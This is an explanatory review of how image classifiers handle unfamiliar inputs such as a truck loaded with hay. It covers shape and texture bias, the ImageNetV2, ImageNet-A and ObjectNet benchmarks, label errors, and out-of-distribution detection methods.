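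Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, repeated the texture experiment on a much larger scale. They used computer models of objects to make 120,000 pictures in which each object had the wrong texture. The pictures showed the objects from many viewpoints, with and without shading and the shadows that objects cast on themselves.

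People were much better than any of the networks at naming the shape. The difference was largest when the outline was the only clue, and smaller when the pictures included shading. Real trucks always have some shading, so experiments with flat cut-outs probably understate how well networks would recognize shapes on the road.

Shading helped people mainly with unusual views of objects, but it helped networks mainly with the usual ones. Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern. That may be right, but at least part of the difference could have a simpler explanation. People recognise most objects from the usual views even without shading, so adding it can't help much. Networks may do so badly on unusual views that shading alone isn't enough for them to recognise the object.

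### Recognising objects from fragments

A truck under hay shows only parts of its outline. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues tested how well people and neural networks recognise objects from such parts. They replaced the outlines of 48 photographed objects, from 12 everyday categories, with separate dots or short line segments. They varied the number of fragments over nine levels, from 12% to 100% of the most that fit along the outline without overlapping.

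Fifty people took part, half viewing dots and half viewing segments. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of the 12 categories. Guessing would give 8.3% accuracy. The researchers also tested 1,038 networks. They could translate the ImageNet answers of 621 of these networks directly into the 12 categories. They also gave every network a new final layer, trained on 120 fragmented pictures of other objects at each level.

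The paper fits a curve to the accuracy of the people and to that of the networks that came already trained. The curves give roughly these averages:

| Fragments shown | People | Networks as they were | Networks with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

Both people and networks had done almost perfectly on the original colour photographs. Without a new final layer, most networks did little better than guessing, however many fragments the pictures contained. Networks given a new final layer matched people on the pictures with the fewest fragments, but improved much less than people did as the number of fragments grew.

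The improvement from the new layer means that the networks had extracted some information about shape that their original final layer didn't use. Baker and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a network that classifies images by texture may still contain information about shape that some other cue overrides. An experiment that records only the label can't distinguish a network that lacks a cue from one that gives it too little weight.

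*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract about the same experiment, describes all the networks as far below human levels on the fragmented pictures. But the 2025 paper reports that GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, came close to human accuracy with no extra training. The test pictures weren't public at the time, so the model can't have learned them in advance.

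### Which gaps have closed

GPT-4o fits a general trend in which networks trained on more pictures recognized the fragments more accurately. Across the 1,038 networks, the number of training pictures had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy. The training sets ranged from a few hundred pictures to more than five billion. The amount of computation per picture had a correlation of only 0.33, and the type of architecture mattered little on average. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that both people and networks may learn to join up fragments from large amounts of visual experience, without a special mechanism for it.

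The researchers support this by comparing dots with line segments. A segment, unlike a dot, shows which way the outline continues, so anyone who joins up fragments should do better with segments. People did, and so did the networks on average. The advantage was larger in networks with more training data, and networks with a larger advantage were also more accurate on the task. Networks trained specifically to join up fragments developed a stronger shape bias than networks trained directly to use shape. This makes it harder to argue that a system that learns from examples can't learn to use shape.

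Some networks now also take account of the arrangement of parts, which the 2018 networks ignored. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 networks on visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same square tiles, arranged to show, say, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it names both pictures correctly, which it couldn't do if it ignored how the tiles were arranged.

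Networks trained in the ordinary way on labelled pictures failed this test, whether they were convolutional networks or vision transformers, a newer architecture in which every part of the picture can directly influence every other part. But vision transformers trained on pictures without labels, or on pictures with text, did well. The difference remained even between networks with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures.

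Doshi and colleagues also looked inside the successful networks. The deeper layers kept information about where each tile was, while the description of each tile came to include information from distant parts of the picture. When the researchers stopped distant parts from influencing these descriptions in the middle layers, the network's score on the anagrams fell sharply. This is good evidence that the successful networks were combining parts, because the experiment changed the network itself rather than only comparing scores.

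Changes in training can also make an ordinary ResNet-50 rely more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training modelled on how human vision develops from infancy. One version had a shape bias of 0.83, close to the human range, but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. Another had a shape bias of 0.70, and its accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. The preference for texture is therefore not inherent to this architecture, and it can be reduced without making the network worse at ordinary pictures.

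Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models*, found something similar with faces. Networks trained on photographs of faces did very badly at telling faces apart by geometry alone, but networks trained only on faces without texture also worked on faces with texture. If texture is available in training, a network may never need to learn shape.

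At least one kind of network now does as well as people at judging three-dimensional shape. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested networks that had learned from sequences of pictures taken from different viewpoints, together with information about how the viewpoint moved. The networks matched the accuracy of 350 people at finding the odd one out among several pictures of objects, without any training on that task. Their outputs also predicted which pictures people would get wrong and how long people would take. Standard vision networks do considerably worse than people on the same pictures.

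This impressive result shows that networks can learn a representation of shape that carries over between viewpoints. But the task doesn't involve naming anything. A network could match two photographs of the same vehicle under the same hay without identifying it as a truck. Someone would still need to connect the representation to the word "truck".

Most of these experiments leave out motion, which is another clue. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, compared networks with people and with recordings from a part of the macaque brain involved in recognising objects. When Kar disrupted the appearance of objects but kept their motion, most video-recognition networks did poorly, while people and the macaque neurons remained reliable. Networks that learn by predicting what will happen next did much better than the other video networks, although they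 didn't reproduce everything that happened in the macaque brain. A pile of hay moving along a road at 50 miles an hour is probably on a truck, and a system given video could in principle use that clue.

A network can match people's accuracy without using the same cues. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) studied hundreds of networks on a version of ImageNet with improved labels. About 30% were within the range of human accuracy and four were above it. To find out which parts of a picture people use, they had players of an online game highlight the regions that most helped in recognising the object. They then measured which regions most influenced each network's answer.

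As networks became more accurate, the regions they used at first became more similar to the regions people highlighted. Agreement peaked with a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny malicious changes to pictures, then dropped steeply for more accurate networks. Linsley and colleagues say these networks exploit features such as background textures. They partly reversed the drop by training networks to use the regions people had highlighted, which also made the networks' answers more like those of people. More data alone seems to improve accuracy without ensuring that the improvement comes from features of the object.

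Large vision-language models can come close to people at recognising fragmented outlines, some transformers use the arrangement of an object's parts, and networks trained on multiple views equal people at comparing three-dimensional shapes. Networks still do worse than people most clearly on plain silhouettes, where people beat all of the 200 or so networks, and on objects with the wrong texture, especially when seen from unusual viewpoints.

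### Applying the results to the hay truck

The experimental image most like the hay truck has the shape of a truck and the texture of hay. An ordinary ImageNet network might well classify it as "haystack", or as something unrelated to either object.

A real hay truck should be easier to classify than the altered images in one respect. In those images the wrong texture fills the whole object, but the cab of a hay truck still has its paint, windows and lights, which are the kind of small details that ordinary networks use well. Baker and colleagues' networks kept giving the same answer after the parts of a silhouette had moved. Such a network might also keep answering "truck" however much the hay distorts the overall shape, but it would fail if the hay affected its answer more than the cab did.

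A strong shape bias might not help much either. With hay hanging over the sides, the truck's outline may look more like a haystack than an empty flatbed, so a network that relied on the silhouette could misclassify it. A person presumably notices the cab in front, the wheels underneath, and something supporting the hay. Visual anagrams test this more directly than measures of shape bias do, since they require the network to use the arrangement of parts, but they don't test whether it can ignore a large load that is in the picture.

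A researcher who wanted to know why a particular network fails on hay trucks could start with photographs of ordinary flatbeds that it labels correctly. The next step would be to make several edited versions of each one:

| Edited version | What it adds to the test | What a new error would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| grey patch over the load area | removes the usual surface | the network needed that surface |
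| hay inside the same area | adds the texture of hay | hay counts as evidence for another label |
| hay hanging over the sides | changes the outline | the network needed the outline |
| hay over the sides and a grey patch over the cab | removes the cab | the cab had been enough for the right answer |

Suppose the network answers "truck" for the first version and "haystack" for the second. Both versions hide the same area, so the texture of the hay must have caused the change. Photographs of real hay trucks couldn't show this so clearly, because they would also tend to differ in background, lighting and type of truck. People should also see the edited pictures, because with the cab covered, there may be nothing left to show that the object is a truck, and "haystack" would then be a reasonable answer.

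A grey patch has sharp edges and looks like nothing on a normal road, so the network may react to the patch as well as to the missing part of the image. Using several kinds of patch would help separate the two effects. Comparisons with people also depend on how the test is run. In the fragment experiment, people had only a fifth of a second to look, which makes them less accurate than in ordinary life, but they chose from only 12 answers, which makes the task easier than naming an object with no list.

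Even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't show how often the network fails in use, because that also depends on how common hay trucks are where the camera is.

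## Benchmarks of natural photographs

To measure how often networks fail on unaltered photographs, researchers collect new pictures of familiar categories, run existing classifiers on them without further training, and compare the classifiers' accuracy with their accuracy on the original test set. The three best-known collections date from 2019 and use ImageNet's categories. Their creators chose the photographs in very different ways, so the same loss of accuracy means something different for each collection.

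### A second ImageNet test set

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* introduced ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 pictures meant to match ImageNet's original test set as closely as possible. The pictures came from the image-hosting site Flickr, as ImageNet's had, and dated from a similar upload period. Paid workers on the same crowdsourcing platform that ImageNet had used confirmed what each picture showed.

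Every network did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

The paper considers three explanations for the 11-point drop in accuracy. The first is chance, but with 10,000 pictures it accounts for about one point at most. The second is that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the original test set. If so, the newest networks, which had been tuned the most, should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. The third is that the new pictures were harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. So a slight difference in how people selected the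 photographs was enough to lower a classifier's accuracy by 11 points, even though nobody had set out to make the test harder.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the test itself. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), 48% of the pictures in ImageNetV2 show objects from two or more categories, while the test accepts only one answer. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to such pictures, which are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original set.

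### Photographs chosen to be difficult

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs that neural networks misclassify. They downloaded photographs for 200 of ImageNet's categories and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct category a probability above 15%. They then picked clear pictures from the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter, and the researchers kept 80. The resulting set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 pictures.

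The photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, so a ResNet-50 is bound to do very badly on them. But DenseNet-121, which has a different design and wasn't used in the selection, got only about 2% right. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same categories, and Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. Different networks evidently share weaknesses. We can't infer from the 2% how often networks fail in ordinary use, though, because the filter removed about nine in ten of the dragonfly photographs.

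After looking at tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that classifiers often associate a category with things that tend to appear near it, such as shovels with snow, nails with wood, and garbage trucks with dumpsters. A network might therefore answer "garbage truck" when shown a dumpster with no truck in the picture. In the hay truck example, the hay instead pushes the answer away from "truck".

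For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, and did not use networks to choose the pictures. An app randomly assigned each photograph one of four kinds of room, one of 50 rotations of the object and one of three viewpoints. This breaks up the usual associations, such as a teapot with a kitchen table. The set contains 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures.

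Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, objected that ObjectNet's photographs are more cluttered than ImageNet's, so a network may be naming another object in the picture. He drew a box around the intended object in 18,574 pictures and ran networks on the boxes alone. This recovered 10 to 15 points of the reported loss in accuracy. When he ran networks on both the boxes and the whole pictures using his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. A large gap remained, and Borji found that many of the pictures are hard for people too.

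ObjectNet has the best controls of the three sets, but it provides little evidence about trucks because its objects had to be small enough for someone to pick up and turn around at home. The only car in the project appeared in an animation that showed workers how to rotate their objects.

### Effective robustness

A network that is better at everything will also be better at unfamiliar photographs. To find out whether it handles the change itself any better, researchers first work out what its ordinary accuracy would lead them to expect. For ImageNetV2, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* found that a straight line gives a close prediction, with both accuracies in percent:

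predicted new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on the new pictures minus this prediction. ResNet-152, for example, scored 78.3% on the original test set, so the line predicts 66.7% on the new pictures. It scored 67.0%, which gives it an effective robustness of 0.3 points. A network with the same original score and 75% on the new pictures would have an effective robustness of 8.3 points.

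Networks became much more accurate between 2012 and 2018, but they still lost about as much on the new pictures as their accuracy implied. The best network in the study beat AlexNet by 28 points on the new pictures, but its effective robustness was 0.4 points and AlexNet's was 1.5. Both are close to zero, given a margin of about one point on each score.

Borji summarises a much larger comparison by Taori and colleagues (2020), who tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Resistance to artificial changes, such as added noise, only weakly predicted performance on photographs that differed naturally. A network that does well on edited pictures of hay trucks might therefore still do badly on new, unedited ones. Training on larger and more varied data helped but didn't close the performance gap.

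### CLIP and later models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million pictures with captions from the web, and it has no fixed list of categories. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes how such a model classifies a picture. One network, f, turns the image I into a list of numbers, and another, g, does the same for each category name C. The answer is the category whose list points in the direction closest to the image's:

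answer = the category C with the highest cos( f(I), g(C) )

In practice, developers put the category name into a phrase. The phrases for *Perception Encoder* (2025), a later model of the same kind, include "a photo of a dirty {c}" and "a photo of the hard to see {c}", where {c} stands for the category name. A developer could add "a photo of a truck carrying hay" without collecting new pictures, but only if they thought of hay trucks beforehand.

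Current models do far better than the networks of 2019 on the two sets where those networks did worst. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) looked for labelling mistakes by running two current models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a large version of SigLIP 2 (a successor to CLIP), on all three sets. They report how often the two models agreed and how often the shared answer contradicted the label, which gives a minimum score for each model. On ImageNet-A, the models agreed on 3,541 of the 7,500 pictures, and 85.2% of those answers matched the label, so each model was right about at least 3,017 pictures, or 40%.

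| Test set | Earlier network | Minimum for both GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 72% (best in the original study) | 60% |
| ImageNet-A | about 2% (DenseNet-121) | 40% |
| ObjectNet | 26% (ResNet-50) | 58% |

The real scores are almost certainly higher, because the minimum leaves out every picture that only one of the models got right. For ImageNetV2, the minimum is too low to be informative.

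Higher ordinary accuracy can't explain GPT-5.4's result on ImageNet-A, because it scored 72.5% on ImageNet's original labels, less than ResNet-152 did years earlier. Some of this apparent robustness may come from the way the test works. GPT-5.4 answers in its own words, and a program then looks for the nearest category name. This probably lowers its score on fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of terrier, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out of ImageNet-A. But this seems unlikely to account for a difference of 38 points or more.

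### Familiar pictures or better generalisation?

Researchers disagree about how to explain this improvement. Some think fewer of the test pictures are unfamiliar to these models, because a large enough sample of the web contains sketches, photographs from odd angles and probably many hay trucks. A test set that was out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet may not be for CLIP. Others think the models have learned something about objects that carries over to pictures unlike any in their training data.

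ObjectNet is better suited to settling this than ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-A. The photographs in those two test sets came from public websites, so a model trained on the web may have learned from the same pictures. Barbu and colleagues had ObjectNet's photographs taken specially, so the pictures were new to any model trained before 2019. The team also put a red border around each published picture so researchers can check whether it has ended up in training data.

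Results on ObjectNet suggest that captions aren't essential, since D'Amour and colleagues doubled their accuracy on it with a larger network trained on more images. But more data doesn't always help this much. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training the same network design on ten times as much data raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by less than ten points.

Madan argues that varied data leads a network to develop internal representations that stay the same when an object's appearance changes, and that these representations also work on kinds of pictures that were absent from training. If so, web data helps partly by making the model better at generalising, and the two explanations are less opposed than they seem.

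The most direct test of whether a classifier relies on familiar pictures is to remove them from its training data. A researcher deletes the training images most similar to each test picture, retrains the model from scratch and repeats the test. The researcher also trains a second model after deleting the same number of images at random, to measure how much of any loss in accuracy comes from having less data. If accuracy collapses only in the first model, the original classifier depended on look-alikes, but if accuracy holds up, it must have learned something more general. The outcome depends on how the researcher measures similarity, since deleting every picture of a truck under hay is very different from deleting every picture of a farm vehicle.

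Wiedemer and colleagues counted how often concepts occur in CLIP's training data. Their results give some support to both sides of the debate over symbolic representation, since CLIP coped with new combinations of objects but did best when each object was common on its own. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Learning for Robust Vision-Language Alignment under OOD Concepts* (2026) likewise describes the match between pictures and words as collapsing for concepts absent from training. That would matter more for an entirely new kind of vehicle than for a truck carrying hay.

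Volkov and colleagues cut out the largest labelled object in each ImageNet picture and tested models on the cut-out alone. Accuracy fell by 10.8 points for EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, and by 5.6 points for Gemma 4, a general-purpose model from Google that handles text and images. This fits the idea that the newer models depend less on an object's surroundings, although the comparison isn't perfectly fair because a whole picture often has several acceptable answers and a cut-out has fewer. EVA-02 remained more accurate than Gemma 4 overall.

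Volkov and colleagues also looked at toys, drawings and other imitations of real objects, which belong to familiar categories but look unfamiliar. EfficientNetV2, which also learned from ImageNet's labels, scored 9.8 points lower on these than on single-label pictures in general, while GPT-5.4 scored only 2.3 points lower. The researchers suggest that learning from language helps models generalise. But GPT-5.4 has presumably seen far more drawings than EfficientNetV2 has, so the first view explains the result equally well.

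Even the newest models lose accuracy on some kinds of unfamiliar input. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested several on visual puzzles such as jigsaws and folding tasks, with one set of standard puzzles and another that the paper calls out-of-distribution:

| Model | Standard puzzles | Out-of-distribution puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% |

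None of these models was trained specifically on the puzzles, so the second set was not necessarily less familiar to them than the first. It may just be harder, and the same problem arose with ImageNetV2. Solving folding puzzles is also a very different task from naming a truck.

### Two right answers, one permitted label

All these scores depend on the labels being right, and the hay truck shows why they might not be. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists the 1,000 categories of the standard test, and number 958 is "hay". The list also includes "garbage truck", "tow truck", "trailer truck", "fire engine", "pickup", "moving van", "tractor" and "barn", but no plain "truck". A photograph of a tractor-trailer loaded with hay therefore has two correct labels, "trailer truck" and "hay", and may well have a third, "car wheel". The standard test accepts only one. If the hay is on an ordinary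 flatbed without a trailer, none of the truck categories fits well, and "hay" is arguably the best answer on the list.

The correct label for an ImageNet picture depends on the search that found it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that ImageNet's creators searched the web for each category and used the search term as the label. Workers then only had to confirm that the picture contained the object. If a photograph of a hay truck turned up in a search for "hay", its label is "hay". A network trained on enough such pictures would learn to label hay trucks "hay". This output would match the training labels, so it would not show that the network had failed to recognise trucks.

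Disagreements of this kind are common. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* sampled 2,156 pictures with several objects and found that in 650, most annotators chose a main object other than the official label. Networks seemed to do worse on pictures with several objects, but the difference almost disappeared when naming any object in the picture counted as correct. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 60% of models' errors to missing labels for other objects in the picture. One of its examples is a farm scene labeled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence.

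Volkov and colleagues reviewed all 50,000 pictures in the standard version of the test set. Seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from several AI models, marked every object that someone would notice straight away. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures had more than one correct label. With the new labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, so nearly a fifth of its apparent errors disappeared. EVA-02's accuracy rose only from 91.3% to 91.4%.

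The reason seems to be that EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's mistakes. The same group had earlier relabelled 625 of the categories, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model was right by the old labels, by the new ones and by both. Calculated from these figures, EVA-02 gave the old, wrong label to about 61% of the 2,972 pictures that were mislabelled but did show something from another category. GPT-4o, which is not an ImageNet classifier, did so for about 38%. These were test pictures, so EVA-02 can't have memorised their labels and must have learned the habits behind them. A high ImageNet score therefore partly measures how well a network has learned to label pictures the way ImageNet does.

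The new labels aren't perfect either. When Kisel and colleagues showed annotators difficult pictures that GPT-4o had labelled differently, the annotators replaced their label with GPT-4o's or added it about half the time.

The harder test sets also contain wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of the 7,500 pictures in ImageNet-A are mislabelled, as are at least 436 of the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures they examined. ImageNet-A had the highest error rate of the six sets they checked. This makes sense, because selecting pictures that a network seems to get wrong also selects pictures that the network got right but a person mislabelled. But a label error rate of about 6% can't explain an accuracy of 2%, so the networks of 2019 did fail on most of those photographs.

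### A direct test with hay trucks

Nobody designed these three test sets to measure how well classifiers recognise loaded vehicles. A fair test would use new photographs that no model could have trained on, chosen without looking for a model's mistakes. It would include two photographs of each truck from the same spot, one with the truck empty and one with it carrying hay. Other loads, such as timber or gravel under a tarpaulin, would show whether hay is a special problem. The set would also need photographs of haystacks, barns and bales with no truck nearby, because otherwise a model that always answers "truck" would get a perfect score.

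Hay trucks usually appear on farms, so the test has to separate the effect of the hay from that of the surroundings. This requires empty trucks on farm roads and loaded ones in cities. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Share of trucks recognised | Empty | Carrying hay |
|---|---|---|
| City street | 95% | 80% |
| Farm road | 92% | 60% |

Here the farm alone lowers the score by 3 points and the hay alone by 15, but together they lower it by 35. A model with these results can usually recognize the truck when one feature is unfamiliar, but fails much more often when the hay and the farm both suggest "haystack". Someone who tested only hay trucks on farms would attribute the entire drop to the hay.

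The wording of the question also affects the results. Kisel and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests make models look better than they are, and that replacing random wrong answers with easily confused ones lowers accuracy by 10 to 15 points. Choosing between "truck", "teapot", "violin" and "dog" would be too easy, so the options should include "haystack" and "barn". It would be better still to ask two questions, first what the picture shows, with both "hay" and "truck" counting as correct, and then whether there is a truck in it. A model that answers "hay" and then "yes" has recognised the truck. For a classifier with a fixed list of categories, the tester could check whether any kind of truck is among its five best guesses.

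People should take the test too, and pictures in which hardly anyone finds the truck should go in a separate group. A thousand pairs of photographs would be enough to measure a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70% to within about three percentage points.

The results would be most useful for a model whose training data is public. Researchers could count the photographs of hay trucks in that data, delete them, retrain the model and see whether it still recognised the trucks in the new photographs.

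## Whether a classifier can tell that an image is unfamiliar

A classifier that labels a hay truck "haystack" does less harm if it also indicates that the label may be wrong, because a person or another part of the system can then check. The classifier's confidence is an obvious but limited signal, because softmax divides 100% among the known categories and leaves nothing for "none of these".

### Confidence far from the training data

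Suppose a classifier with three categories gives a hay truck scores of 1 for "haystack", 0.6 for "barn" and 0.2 for "truck". Softmax turns these into 47%, 32% and 21%, which looks like uncertainty. If all three scores were ten times as large, their order would be the same, but "haystack" would get 98% because the gap between the top two scores would be 4 instead of 0.4.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks using ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, give high-confidence predictions for almost any input if its pixel values are multiplied by a large enough number. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying all the pixel values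 by an ever larger number eventually moves the input into a region that extends without end. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%.

Real pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting images. None of its ten categories is a number, but it was 80% confident on average about photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% for ordinary test images.

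Hein and colleagues reduced this confidence by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers to them. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten categories, and to 26% on house numbers. On photographs of everyday objects from another collection, it was still 76%. A photograph of a hay truck is much more like those photographs than like noise, so this training would probably not help with it.

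### How detectors score an image

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors leave the classifier unchanged and calculate a score for how familiar each image is. They flag images with scores below a threshold.

The simplest detector flags an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence in its top label, called the maximum softmax probability, falls below a threshold. A threshold of 70% would flag the hay truck image classified with 47% confidence but not the one classified with 98%.

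Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the energy score instead. In its simplest form, the negative energy is

−E(x) = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where zₖ is again the score for category k. For scores of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the negative energy is 4.4. Lowering every score by ten wouldn't change the confidence, but it would reduce the negative energy to −5.6, so the energy score also reflects the total amount of evidence. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network was 100% confident about a familiar picture and 99% confident about a house number, while the negative energies were 11.2 and 7.1.

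The energy score has a weakness with hay trucks. It adds up the evidence for all categories, so strong evidence for "haystack" makes a picture seem as familiar as strong evidence for "truck" does.

Other detectors measure the distance to the training examples. The developer runs the training pictures through the network and saves the features, which are the numbers in the last layer before the scores. For each category c, the developer calculates the average features μ(c). The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new picture with features f is then

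min over c of (f − μ(c))ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ(c))

where S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary within a category. A deviation counts for less in a direction where large deviations are common. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also describes a simpler version, which takes the distance to the k-th nearest training picture.

Distances between features help detect an unfamiliar object only if the features distinguish it from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes the two. As a result, the Mahalanobis distance was hardly better than guessing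 for telling dogs from cats.

Vision-language models allow a detector to use words. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe two earlier methods that use CLIP. MCM compares the picture with the name of each known category and applies softmax to the similarities. NegLabel adds thousands of words that are unlike any of the known names, and calculates

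familiarity = Σ over known names of exp(s/τ) / Σ over all words of exp(s/τ)

where s is the similarity between the picture and the word, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. An unfamiliar picture can now match one of the extra words instead of a known category. But if "truck" is a known name and "hay" is one of the extra words, a hay truck may match "hay" best, and the detector would then reject a truck.

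Hu and colleagues' method starts from the same words and adjusts the words' representations as test pictures arrive, using the pictures for which NegLabel already gives a fairly confident result. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) instead uses language models to generate names for the unknown categories. Other detectors check a classifier's output against logical rules.

### Results on near and far cases

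Researchers mostly use two measures. The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unknown picture a lower familiarity score than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. For the other measure, FPR95, they set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known pictures, then count what share of the unknown ones it also accepts. Lower is better. (Some papers reverse the roles, so that the detector must catch 95% of the unknown pictures and the false positives are known ones.)

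Results depend heavily on whether the unknown pictures are "far" cases, such as close-ups of textures, or "near" cases, which are harder to tell from the known categories. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods on the same test sets, and Hu and colleagues later used their benchmark for methods based on CLIP. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories as the known ones, the AUROCs were:

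| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| energy score | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| distance to nearest training pictures | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| CLIP, known names only (MCM) | 60.1% | 84.8% |
| CLIP, extra words (NegLabel) | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| CLIP, Hu and colleagues | 85.8% | 97.7% |

The first four rows are for a ResNet-50, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement in the last row comes from the method and how much from CLIP. Hu and colleagues' detector has an FPR95 of 13% on far cases and 53% on near ones, so even this detector misses more than half of the near cases.

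The gap between near and far test sets exists partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets by how badly detectors did on them. They did this because ImageNet's categories are so varied that they couldn't easily say which unknown categories were similar to them. Hu and colleagues' method can adapt to thousands of unknown pictures during the test, an advantage it might lack in a car, which may encounter only one hay truck.

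Better features help a classifier detect unfamiliar objects that resemble the categories it knows. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used DINOv2, a network trained on many unlabelled pictures. In one test with very similar categories, the nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 17% with DINOv2's features, compared with 30% for a method based on CLIP.

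Li and colleagues argue that there is a limit to how well a model's features can separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a test where the unknown images resembled the known ones. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a more complex classifier might separate the same features better.

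### Should a detector flag the hay truck?

A detector built to reject unknown categories should accept the hay truck, because "truck" is one of the classifier's categories, but a detector of unusual appearance should flag it. Researchers disagree about which kind of detector they want. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts sketches and other unusual pictures of known objects as images to reject, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also tests whether its detector catches them. The reason for rejecting such images, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), is that unusual appearance can make a network's output unreliable.

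Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view, since a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't mark an odd-looking dog as unknown. Their "full-spectrum" test adds blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of known objects to those a detector should accept. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on the near cases. The AUROC for maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A method that sorts the categories into groups and uses both the groups and the categories had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Progress since then seems slow. The new method in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) did about as well on this test as older ones, and worse than one from 2022.

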